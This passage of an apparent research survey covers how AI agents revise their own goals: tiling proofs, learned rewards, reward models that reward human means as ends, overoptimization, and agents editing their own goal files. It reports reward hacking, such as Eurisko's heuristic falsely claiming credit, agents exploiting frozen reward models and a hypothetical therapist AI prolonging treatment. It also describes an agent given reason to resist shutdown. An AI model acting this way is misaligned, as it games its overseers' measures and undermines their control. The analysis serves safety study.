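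**The successor can use weaker axioms.** If a robot uses T plus an axiom that whatever T proves about streets is true, it can approve a successor that uses plain T. With 100 layers of such axioms, it can approve a chain of 100 successors, each with one layer fewer. A robot that rewrote itself every night would run out of layers after 100 nights, and then it couldn't approve even an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this limit, but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

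**The agent can use probabilities instead of proofs.** In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász constructed a system that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which hosted the work, described the result as a "loophole" in that theorem in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). The system satisfies

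$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P\bigl(a < P(\varphi) < b\bigr) = 1,$$

so it knows its own probabilities as precisely as anyone likes, but never exactly. This small gap avoids paradox. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 0.5". If P(G) were below 0.5, the system would be certain of that, and so certain of G, which would make P(G) equal to 1. If it were above 0.5, the system would be certain that G is false, which would make P(G) equal to 0. So P(G) is exactly 0.5, and the system can't tell on which side of 0.5 it lies.

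**The agent can learn to trust its later beliefs.** The system above isn't practical to compute. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives a method that a computer can run, at least in principle. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it thinks for longer. The probability it gives a statement, on the condition that it will later consider that statement more than 95% likely, is roughly 95% or more, even if it now thinks the statement is unlikely. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that this guarantee gives the system only limited-precision access to its future beliefs, which again avoids paradoxes like G. However, the system's early beliefs can be almost anything, so the guarantee offers little protection to an agent that must decide soon whether to approve a rewrite.

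Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when an agent that maximises expected utility would leave itself unmodified. In *Understanding Trust*, they say that an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that later self, given the chance. They prove that one kind of agent never strictly prefers a self-modification, even though it doesn't know which actions it will later take, only that it will choose them by expected utility. The proof assumes that the world responds to what the agent does and not to how it thinks, that its separate choices coordinate well, and that each modification changes its response to just one situation.

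The agent must also know how good its later choice will be without knowing what it will choose. Demski and colleagues regard this as a weakness and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The unsigned note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this requirement. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by some amount, its preference for modifying itself is at most that amount. Under further conditions, the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

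Two papers accept less than a general guarantee. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only that an agent approximately trust its successor for a limited period. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) suggests allowing only a small, fixed set of self-modifications, though this would somewhat limit the agent's ability to improve. It also considers pausing the agent after each change until a check is complete. A goal-revision rule could work within such limits, for example by promoting means to ends only from a short list, with weights that people had tested in advance.

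### A reliable successor with a different goal

All this work on trust keeps the goal fixed. Demski and colleagues use a single utility function throughout, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tiling agents build successors with goals like their own. In the project description *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski suspects that the most accessible results will mainly cover AIs whose values are "entirely pinned down". He has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem because results about probabilities seem strong enough, and he hopes to extend those results to agents that are uncertain about values.

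An agent that trusts its successor's reasoning has most of what it needs to trust its successor's choices, but only if the goal stays the same. Suppose tonight's rewrite leaves the delivery robot's knowledge and planning intact but makes staying charged a goal in itself. When a route is long, the new robot will correctly conclude that it scores higher by staying on the dock. The old robot can trust every forecast the new one will make and still have good reason to prevent the rewrite. Better forecasting would only make the new robot better at finding occasions to stay on the dock.

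The proof by Demski and colleagues fails at the same point, because it assumes that the later self will choose whatever is best by the present utility function. If the later self maximises something else, the present self can't take assurance from knowing that the later self will choose well by its own standard. Moser and colleagues also compare programs by a fixed score, so if an update changes the goal, somebody first has to decide whose goal the score represents.

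The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes that a revision should preserve the goals people have authorised, or change them only with human authorisation. It adds that earlier guarantees need checking again if a revision alters the mechanism that selects later revisions. Promotion would often alter that mechanism, since a robot that judges updates by its current goal has a new standard after each rewrite. A goal that keeps passing a check based on itself may just be a fixed point of the rule. To avoid judging a goal by itself, the check would have to keep using the original goal or require a person's approval each time.

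### When a discovery forces a change

An agent can't always avoid the problem by keeping its old goal. Designers state a goal in terms of some model of the world, and the agent may discover that the model is wrong. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. An ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. His example is an agent that has to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms.

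If a Gödel machine's axioms stated facts about the environment as certain, a discovery like this could contradict them. The machine accepts its own observations as theorems, so the contradiction would make its system inconsistent. It could then prove anything, including that an arbitrary rewrite is an improvement. Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic predictions avoid some conflicts of this kind, but the agent can't use them to work out what a goal about atoms means in a model without atoms.

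De Blanc proposes translating the goal through a map φ from the new model to the old one. For each state s in the new model, φ gives a probability that it corresponds to each state o in the old model. The new utility is then the average of the old utilities:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{o} \varphi(o \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(o).$$

To find φ, the method also constructs a map in the other direction and adjusts both maps to make the two models' predictions match as closely as possible. Translating a new model's state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give nearly the same answer as predicting it directly in the new model. The same should hold in reverse, and the two models should also predict the same observations for the agent.

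In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows, in rounded numbers, the best map his program found in ten runs. The last column applies the same map to a goal de Blanc doesn't discuss, standing on the third of the four squares.

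| New square | Matching old square | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted the right end still goes there, as most people would expect. The agent that wanted the third square now goes to the fourth, because that is still one step from the right end. But if its designers chose the third square because it was two steps from the left end, the agent should still go to the third. The map preserves only what the old model could predict, which doesn't include the designers' reasons for choosing a goal.

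De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models. He rejects the alternative of giving the agent a goal that refers only to its sensory inputs. Such a goal would avoid the crisis because no new theory changes those inputs, but he objects that designers care about the world outside and that the agent might manipulate its inputs.

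De Blanc's map translates a goal using only the structure of the old and new models, not what the agent has found useful. If the new model just renames the old states, the goal stays the same. A promotion rule, by contrast, can replace the goal even when the old model was completely right, as the delivery robot's was.

The distinction is less clear when several maps fit almost equally well. De Blanc's program found several such solutions even for the corridor, though there it could compare their scores. In a richer world, the evidence might not favour any one map, and an agent that picked whichever map made its goal easiest to satisfy would in effect be choosing a new goal. Demski says tiling theory would need a better account of where an agent's ontology comes from to handle such cases, and he calls his own ideas about this murky and speculative.

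## Learned reward functions in meta-learning

The Gödel machine has to prove in advance that a change will help. Researchers in meta-learning, the study of systems that learn how to learn, instead try out a reward function and measure the results. An inner agent learns how to act from the reward function, while an outer process changes that function so that agents trained on it do better by a fixed measure, the *outer objective*.

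Suppose a company runs delivery robots in many towns, 70% with short routes and 30% with long ones. Rewarding a robot for staying charged, as an end in itself, saves it enough planning time to deliver 21 parcels a day instead of 20. If the bonus is 1 point per charged minute, the robots on long routes never leave the dock, and the fleet averages 0.7 × 21 = 14.7 parcels, fewer than the 20 it would average without the bonus. At 0.3 points a minute, a robot gives up 9 points of bonus on a long trip but earns 10 for making it, so every robot keeps delivering and the average is 21. An outer process that selects the bonus by parcels delivered would settle on something like 0.3. Each robot would still value being charged for its own sake, but only at a weight that increases deliveries.

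### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a formal search problem, with evolution as their model. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, yet what animals want is food, sex and play. If F(h) is the *fitness* of an agent's whole life h, the best reward function for a type of agent A is

$$r^*=\arg\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),M\rangle}\left[F(h)\right].$$

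To test a candidate reward function r, the experimenter draws an environment M from the range P that the agent might face, lets a new agent learn there from r for one lifetime, and records its fitness. The experimenter then selects the r with the highest average fitness over many such lifetimes. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the selected function can't do worse than one that rewards fitness itself, because that function is also a candidate.

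In one of the 2009 experiments, a means becomes an end in the sense used here. An agent lives for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness goes up by one for every step on which it isn't hungry. Drinking doesn't raise fitness, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best reward based on hunger alone also penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04 a step, on a scale where eating earned between 0.5 and 1, and only penalties close to that helped. Some reward functions made avoiding thirst so attractive that the agents didn't eat often enough.

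In another experiment, food appeared in boxes only in the second half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a smaller penalty for a hungry step when a box was half open (−0.01 instead of −0.05). The agent therefore practised opening boxes while they were still empty, and already knew how when the food arrived. Again, some reward functions encouraged this too strongly, and their agents opened boxes without taking the time to eat.

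### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, a simulated bird hunts worms in three dead-end corridors. It can see a worm only when standing on it, and after it eats one, the next appears in a different corridor. The bird plans as if what it sees now were all there is to know about the world, so it keeps expecting food where it has found food before. The table gives the averages they report for lifetimes of 10,000 steps.

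| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| For eating only | 1.09 |
| None (the bird moves at random) | 60.5 |
| Best found: a little for eating, much more for variety | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating worms gets stuck and eats about one. The best reward function gives a bird 0.147 for eating a worm and up to 0.989 for doing something it hasn't recently done in that place. An action it last took there ten steps ago earns 0.89, about six times as much as a worm. This bird is rewarded mainly for varying its actions, yet it eats nearly 400 times as many worms as the first bird.

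Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, explain such results by the agent's limitations. They let the bird see the worm but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan. With no planning, the choice of reward made no difference. With a horizon of eight steps or more, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, rewarding only worms was already optimal. At horizons in between, a different reward helped a great deal, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning. When the bird couldn't see the worm, it caught about 75 worms per 1,000 steps with the best reward, but a bird that tracked the worm's possible locations caught 115.

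This is a better argument for turning means into ends than the fact that those means are widely useful. It also explains why potential-based shaping isn't always enough. Shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, but an agent with a short life or a poor model of the world may never find them, and may do better with a lasting change in what it pursues. Singh and colleagues argue that a bonus for opening the boxes is useful only if it outlasts the long period in which they are empty.

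The same argument suggests that promoted ends should be temporary. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a goal different from its designer's. If the bird later learned to remember where it had looked, it would no longer need a taste for variety to make up for its poor memory, and that taste might lead it away from worms it could easily find. An agent that grows more capable therefore needs a way to give up ends that suited it earlier, which most goal-revision rules don't provide.

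### Learning the reward by gradient

Trying thousands of reward functions one by one is feasible only on small grids. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, improved the reward in small steps during the agent's life instead. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended this approach to neural networks that learn their own policies. Let θ be the adjustable numbers in the agent's policy and η those in a second network that produces the learned reward. Each round has two updates:

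$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta J^{\text{task}+\text{learned}}(\theta),\qquad \eta'=\eta+\alpha'\,\nabla_{\theta'}J^{\text{task}}(\theta')\,\nabla_\eta\theta'.$$

J is the agent's expected total reward. The first update changes the policy to increase the task reward and the learned reward combined. The second calculates how a small change in the learned reward would have changed the policy, and how that would have changed the task score. Because the second update counts only the task score, making the learned reward easier to obtain is not in itself an improvement.

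Agents with a learned reward beat ordinary agents on all 15 Atari games tested, and by more than 10% on nine of them (on a scale based on human scores). This comparison somewhat favors the method, because Zheng and colleagues chose the best of several settings for it in each game but left the ordinary agents at their defaults. On five simulated walking and running tasks with delayed rewards, the method improved performance on four and hurt it on the fifth. On three of the five, an agent trained on the learned reward alone did about as well as one that also received the task's reward.

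Zheng and colleagues also tested a simpler bonus, a constant reward for every step the agent stayed alive. This bonus turns continued operation, which Bostrom expects most agents to pursue as a means, into an end. The learned reward did better than the survival bonus on 13 of the 15 Atari games. Survival can be a poor end by itself, even though nearly every task requires it. In the walking tasks, Zheng and colleagues note, an agent rewarded *only* for surviving would fail completely because it would have no reason to move forward.

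### What the learned rewards came to contain

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), Zheng, Oh and colleagues trained a reward network over many lifetimes. Each lifetime started with a random policy that learned only from the network's rewards, and the network adjusted those rewards based on everything the agent had done so far.

In one task, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for 200 attempts. The network learned to reward visits to new places until the agent found the goal, and then to reward only going back to it. Two standard curiosity bonuses kept rewarding exploration after the agent had found the goal, which hindered it. In another task, two objects regularly swapped their rewards. A few attempts before each swap, the network began to penalise the agent for going to the currently better object, so the agent adapted faster.

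The task that comes closest to promoting a means to an end has a key and three boxes. The key is worth 0, but the agent can't open a box without it. Agents trained on the task's own reward never learned to open one. The learned reward reflected the need to get the key first, and agents trained on it explored almost optimally. Promoting a means worked well here, but every training room had boxes in it, so the network could not learn from the outer process that a key is worthless in a room without them.

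Zheng and colleagues found that passing on a whole learning policy worked better on the original tasks than passing on a learned reward, and they don't claim that rewards are the best place to store knowledge. The advantage of a learned reward is that it can train a different kind of agent. The reward still worked when the experimenters reversed left and right or switched to another learning algorithm, whereas the transferred policies coped badly with the reversed controls.

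A learned reward may also suit only one stage of training. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) analyses a simple case in which the reward changes as the agent improves. In the first round, the worst action gets the lowest possible reward and every other action gets the highest. Once the agent avoids the worst action, the second worst also gets the lowest reward, and so on. If the process stopped after one round, the best action and the second worst would earn the agent the same reward.

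### Learning the learning rule

*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for their article in *Nature*, describes a much larger recent system, DiscoRL. In this system, a learned network determines how agents update their policies and predictions, including some predictions with no meaning assigned in advance. A large population of agents uses the same network, each agent in its own environment, and the outer process adjusts the network to improve their performance. The agents' rewards still come from their environments, so DiscoRL changes how they learn but not their ends.

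Oh and colleagues discovered a first rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games, and a second, Disco103, by adding two more collections of environments. They tested both on games not used to discover either rule, including NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and report results that beat or rival the best existing algorithms across their benchmarks. Some of the discovered predictions signaled large rewards a moderate time ahead. The agents had in effect learned a new way to judge what is useful, but they did not adopt any of it as an end.

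*GREMLIN* (2026), which follows the same procedure with smaller agents, reports that Disco103 required 2,048 specialised processor cores for 60 hours and that Disco57 reached its best form after about 34.2 billion steps of play. GREMLIN used only 224.8 million steps, though its agents had the easier task of learning from short lists of numbers instead of images.

A discovered rule may also behave unexpectedly outside the conditions it was discovered under. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tests Disco103 on agents whose partners are also learning, and finds that it behaves differently from MAPPO, a standard method for training agents together. Tuning the settings over 432 runs changed Disco103's scores by only 0.001 and 0.016 on two tasks, while MAPPO's rose by 0.062 and 0.121. The paper concludes that the difference comes from the rule itself, so users of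 the finished rule can't easily remove it by tuning.

### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, from the early 1980s, shows what can happen when a system can alter the measure of its own success. Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which could create and alter others. Each heuristic had a number called its *worth*, based on its record of contributing to valuable discoveries, and the program used heuristics with high worth more often.

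Lenat's *EURISKO: A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts* (1983) describes a new heuristic that soon reached almost the highest worth possible. Lenat couldn't see at first what made it so valuable, but it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a promising conjecture. He found such tricks hard to prevent because the heuristics could alter the program's code, including any safeguard he wrote. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the program couldn't change it.

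Eurisko produced many variations and kept those with high worth. A false claim of credit raised worth more easily than a discovery did, so the heuristic survived without any plan to deceive. A rule for revising goals has the same weakness if it promotes whatever is credited with success in the agent's own records. In the worm experiment, by contrast, the experimenter's program counted the worms, and the bird's reward could not change the count.

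### Keys that open nothing

Valuing the key worked well in the key-and-box task, but the maze agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* went on collecting useless keys, even though no outer process had made keys an end. Training may simply have left them with a habit of heading for anything that looked like a key. They also tried to reach the keys in the inventory display, which fits a habit better than a considered plan, though such a habit can waste as much time as a goal.

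*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested something similar with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. The study ran each version about 100 times.

| Version of the grid | Picked up the key | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Locked door, key needed | 100% | 100% |
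| No door, key useless | 17% | 98.9% |
| Two equally short paths, useless key on one | 67.3% | 71.4% |
| The same two paths, no key | n/a | 75.5% |

The 67.3% is less worrying than it looks because both paths were equally short. Picking up the key required no extra steps, so the result can't show that the model would give up anything to get one. It does suggest a preference, since a model choosing at random would rarely take one path so often, though some other feature of the grid might also have made that path more likely. The rate of reaching the goal fell from 75.5% to 71.4%, which could easily be chance in samples of this size.

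The 17% is better evidence, because without a door the key was a distraction. In that version, three quarters of the model's wrong moves took it closer to the key. But perhaps half of all random moves on a grid would do that too, and 97.2% of the model's moves were the best available, so few were wrong. The instructions also explained the symbols for keys and doors, which may have suggested that keys mattered. And the model sometimes misread its surroundings. In the study's ordinary navigation tests, more than half of its wrong moves would have been right on the map that the researchers decoded from its internal activity.

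A better test of whether the key had become an end would put a useless key, say, ten steps out of the model's way. If the model still fetched it after working out that there was no door, explanations in which the key is not an end would be much less convincing.

### What a fixed objective corrects

Meta-learning shows that agents can do well when they treat means as ends, but their success depends largely on the outer objective. In the three-state example, adding extra reward for the middle state lowers the average true reward from 0.97 to −1 a step. An outer process that measured true reward would drop the extra reward, but an agent that judged the change by its revised reward would count 5 points a step and keep it.

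Most proposals for goal revision lack a test like this, one that a revision can fail. Roko's rule discards the old goal, and the delivery robot's rule includes no check on whether more parcels arrive after a promotion. Even the anchored rule, which adds usefulness to the original reward in every round, doesn't use that reward to test revisions. A designer could add such a test, as the company with many robots did. The robots' ends would then change but the company's would not, and the company would have given up the idea of an agent that decides for itself what is worth pursuing.

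A fixed objective also corrects only the failures that appear when agents are evaluated against it. The experimenters could discard thousands of bad reward functions because each one affected only a simulated agent's lifetime. A robot that revises its goal while at work has only one lifetime, and its mistakes affect real customers.

The inner agents in these experiments were also simple learners that did not anticipate changes to their rewards. Their good behaviour is therefore little evidence that an agent able to foresee such changes would not interfere with the outer process. Someone also has to choose the outer objective, and if it is a model trained on human choices, it may already treat some means as ends.

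## Reward models that mistake human means for human ends

Developers often can't write down what they want from an AI system, so they train a *reward model* on people's judgements of the system's behaviour and use its predictions as the reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, works this way. But people choose many things for what they lead to, so a reward model can end up rewarding people's means as if they were ends, even though nobody designed it to.

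### Fitting a reward to choices

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. Their reward model gives every moment of a clip a number r̂. It predicts that a person will prefer clip A to clip B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)}+e^{\hat R(B)}} = \sigma\bigl(\hat R(A)-\hat R(B)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

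where R̂ is the sum of r̂ over the clip and σ is the logistic function. Equal totals give an even chance, a lead of 1 point gives 73% and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Training adjusts r̂ until the choices people actually made are as probable as possible. Meanwhile, an agent learns to earn the predicted reward, and people compare clips of its latest behaviour.

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on a set of simulated robotics tasks using 700 human comparisons between clips, and the agents nearly matched others that learned from the true reward. They also replaced the person with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. After 1,400 of these synthetic choices, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. They suggest this is because the learned reward also credits behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. In effect, some means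 had become ends, which improved performance on these tasks.

### Choices that reveal value

Alice, who chose vegetables over ice cream, may enjoy vegetables or may want to stay healthy. The logistic formula allows only the first explanation, because it ignores everything that happens after a clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, suggest that people score a path by its rewards so far plus the value they anticipate from where it stops:

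$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V(s_T).$$

This score depends on beliefs as well as goals. Two people who both want a robot to reach a treasure quickly may choose opposite paths if one of them thinks a robot that leaves the left edge of the map reappears on the right.

Marklund and colleagues analyze what happens when people choose in this way and a developer fits the standard formula anyway. Suppose someone compares two clips of the delivery robot leaving the depot with a low battery. One clip ends at the dock and the other on the road, and neither shows a delivery. With the numbers used earlier, being at the dock is worth 8.1 and being on the road with a low battery is worth 4.5, since half of those trips fail. Given this difference of 3.6, the person picks the dock 97% of the time. The formula can reproduce this only if the reward model gives the dock 3.6 more points than the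 road, although the true reward of both is 0.

Their Theorem 2 generalises this. When both clips show a single step from the same state, the reward of the starting state cancels. The person chooses s₁ over s₁′ with the probability on the left, and the fitted model predicts the one on the right:

$$\sigma\bigl(V(s_1)-V(s_1')\bigr) \qquad\qquad \sigma\bigl(\hat r(s_1)-\hat r(s_1')\bigr)$$

With unlimited data, the best fit makes the two equal, so for any two states that people compare, the difference in r̂ equals the difference in V. Adding these differences along a chain of comparisons extends the result to states that nobody compared directly. If such chains connect all the states, r̂ equals V plus a constant.

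Theorem 3 applies this to the three-state example, where an agent with the fitted reward stays in the middle state and gets the worst possible average. Theorem 1 required a large reward M in the terminal state, but here the agent fails for any M above (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 when ε is 0.01. The trip to the terminal state is worth making whenever M is above 1, so the agent fails in nearly every case where the person would want it to go.

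More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the theorems already assume an unlimited amount. The proof of Theorem 2 works for any V, so a person's mistaken beliefs about what leads to what would also end up in the reward. Longer clips help somewhat, since anticipated value counts only once, at the end, while rewards count at every step. Marklund and colleagues expect longer clips to give a mixture of reward and value, and argue that this mixture still causes severe misalignment in their example.

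Marklund and Van Roy propose fitting separate reward and value functions, r and V, together. The two are distinguishable from the data because a state's reward counts whenever a path passes through it, while its value counts only if the path ends there. Someone who cares about charging only as a means will prefer a clip that ends at the dock, but has no such reason to prefer one in which the robot visits the dock and then ends up exactly where it would have been anyway.

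To test this, they simulated two people who both wanted a robot to reach one corner of a 25-square grid, but one believed the robot could go through walls. The method recovered the shared goal from either person's choices, but needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human comparisons for a whole Atari game. Learning was faster when both paths in a pair ended in the same state, because the anticipated value then cancels out. A designer could do the same for the delivery robot by showing only pairs of clips that end at the depot with equal battery levels. Real people are unlikely to follow the scoring formula as exactly as the simulated people did.

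### Ladders, therapists and shutdown

Marklund and colleagues take a realistic case from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In three of nine games, the agents' predicted reward rose while their real scores collapsed. One was Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent must use a ladder to reach a key. Marklund and colleagues point to a video in which the predicted reward is high as the agent climbs, and the agent then stays on the ladder indefinitely.

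The ladder example shows what conflation looks like, but it is weaker evidence that human foresight causes it. Most of the labels came from a program that only compared the true game scores within each clip, which involves no foresight. The frozen models were almost certainly trained this way, because Ibarz and colleagues chose the best of several runs and had only one run per game with human labels. Their explanation is that the learned reward was imprecise over short intervals, which an agent could exploit in some games.

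The runs with human labels are better evidence. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, which sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to miss the ball and get an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. Hitting the ball and staying alive are both means to a high score. Ibarz and colleagues had told the annotators to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, so such an instruction is not enough to keep means out of the labels.

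Rewarding a means to an end doesn't always do harm. In the driving game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues found that people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the resulting agent beat one that learned from the game's own score.

Marklund and colleagues add two hypothetical cases. In the first, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive compulsive disorder, who learn to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A reward model fitted to choices between professional transcripts would probably reward the short abstentions. A cured patient leaves and brings the therapist no further reward, so the therapist gets the most reward by arranging short abstentions forever. In the second, a person wants an agent to shut down, and the reward model gives points for steps towards shutdown. The agent has a reason to stay on and keep taking those steps. They accept that a well-meaning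 provider that noticed the therapist's problem would fix it, but warn that the therapist might then pursue some other means.

In the Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues found that agents kept exploiting the reward model only when it was frozen. When it was still being updated, annotators could rate a trick lower as soon as it became common. This correction is possible because the person's goal stays the same and the reward model is wrong about it. If an agent revises its own goal and judges by the new one, there is no such error to correct.

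### Optimising a learned reward hard

A reward model can also fail simply because it is an imperfect copy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by letting a fixed *gold* reward model stand in for people and training *proxy* reward models on its choices. As a language model gets better by the proxy's standard, its gold score rises at first and then falls. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started. The gain in gold score is roughly

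$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where a and b depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. By this formula, the gain has disappeared completely at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaked. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model.

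More data raises the peak very slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and the best gain each proxy could produce grew roughly as √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line, though log M fit almost as well. If the law held exactly, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons.

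Accuracy on a fixed test is also a poor guide to how well a reward model will work in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models that reason before they judge with others that only give an answer. The reasoning models did better on fixed tests but usually did worse when used to train language models. Larger reward models generally gave better results, and partly trained ones sometimes gave better results than fully trained ones.

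If a gold model trained on human choices already treats some means as ends, these experiments can't detect the error, because a proxy that copies the gold model perfectly gets a perfect score. Length may be an example. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports that people tend to prefer long answers to concise ones, and that reward models learn this preference. If people like long answers because those answers usually contain more of what they need, rewarding length rewards a means, and a language model can earn that reward by padding.

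*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids this and still gives valuable results. The paper's model assumes that, given the designer's true preferences, the agent's goal is independent of the facts about its environment. A promotion rule breaks this assumption by writing such facts into the goal, so the paper's theorem doesn't directly cover it. But these facts are about what is useful, so they don't supply the missing information about what people want.

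### Repeating the process

As a language model changes, developers can collect new judgements and retrain the reward model on them, much as Ibarz and colleagues did. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the last.

Early rounds of RLHF can make a bias worse. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) ran five rounds with a language model whose bias was strongly correlated with answer quality. Each round added new comparisons to the old ones and trained a new reward model on them all. The share of biased answers rose rapidly towards 100% in the first three rounds. It rose more slowly in the fourth and much more slowly in the fifth, because the data contained fewer pairs in which only the preferred answer was biased. But the answers also improved more slowly in the fifth round. The reward model had been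 rewarding a trait that merely accompanied good answers, and removing that reward also removed some of the pressure towards good answers.

In *self-rewarding* training, the language model also judges its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had Meta's Llama 2 70B write answers, score them and train on the resulting preferences. Over three rounds it got better at both following instructions and judging. It overtook several well-known systems of the time, including Claude 2 and an early GPT-4, on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, which is at least separate from the training loop. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that the approach does less well in mathematics, and proposes that the model judge each step of its reasoning instead of only whole answers.

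A simple case shows when repetition should help. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a model whose reward for an answer is the log of the probability it already gives that answer. Suppose each round maximises this reward with the usual penalty for moving away from the previous round's model. The new probabilities are then

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\,e^{\lambda \log \pi_t(y)} = \pi_t(y)^{1+\lambda},$$

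where λ is the strength of the training. With λ at 1, a model that starts by giving three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% gives the first 66% after one round, 87% after two and 98% after three. If the likeliest answer is right, the model becomes reliably right. If it is wrong, the model becomes reliably wrong, and its own reward rises either way. Certainty about one answer is a fixed point in the same sense as the stable goals described earlier.

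The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that even without a faulty reward, self-training can make a model worse through the dynamics of optimisation alone. It identifies the circularity of models training their own verifiers as the most important open question about such methods.

Self-rewarding models resemble an agent that revises its own ends more closely than ordinary reward models do, because the standard for judging behaviour changes along with the behaviour. The written instructions for judging may stay the same while the model's interpretation of them changes, much as Totschnig expects an advanced agent's goal to keep its name but change its meaning. The training loop has no step that finds useful means and turns them into ends, but one could add such a step quite easily. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes evidence that language models internally represent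 whether they are on track, and suggests this signal as a basis for self-reward. The signal is close to an estimate of value, so a model trained to maximise it could earn reward for staying on track without ever finishing the task.

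## Language-model agents that edit their own goals

An agent built on a language model can change its goals without any training if it reads them from text it can edit. The model keeps no memory between sessions, so a persistent agent saves files and reads them when the next session starts. One file may hold notes on past work, while another describes the agent's role, values and manner. If the agent has permission to edit that description, it can change the instructions its later sessions will follow.

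### SOUL.md

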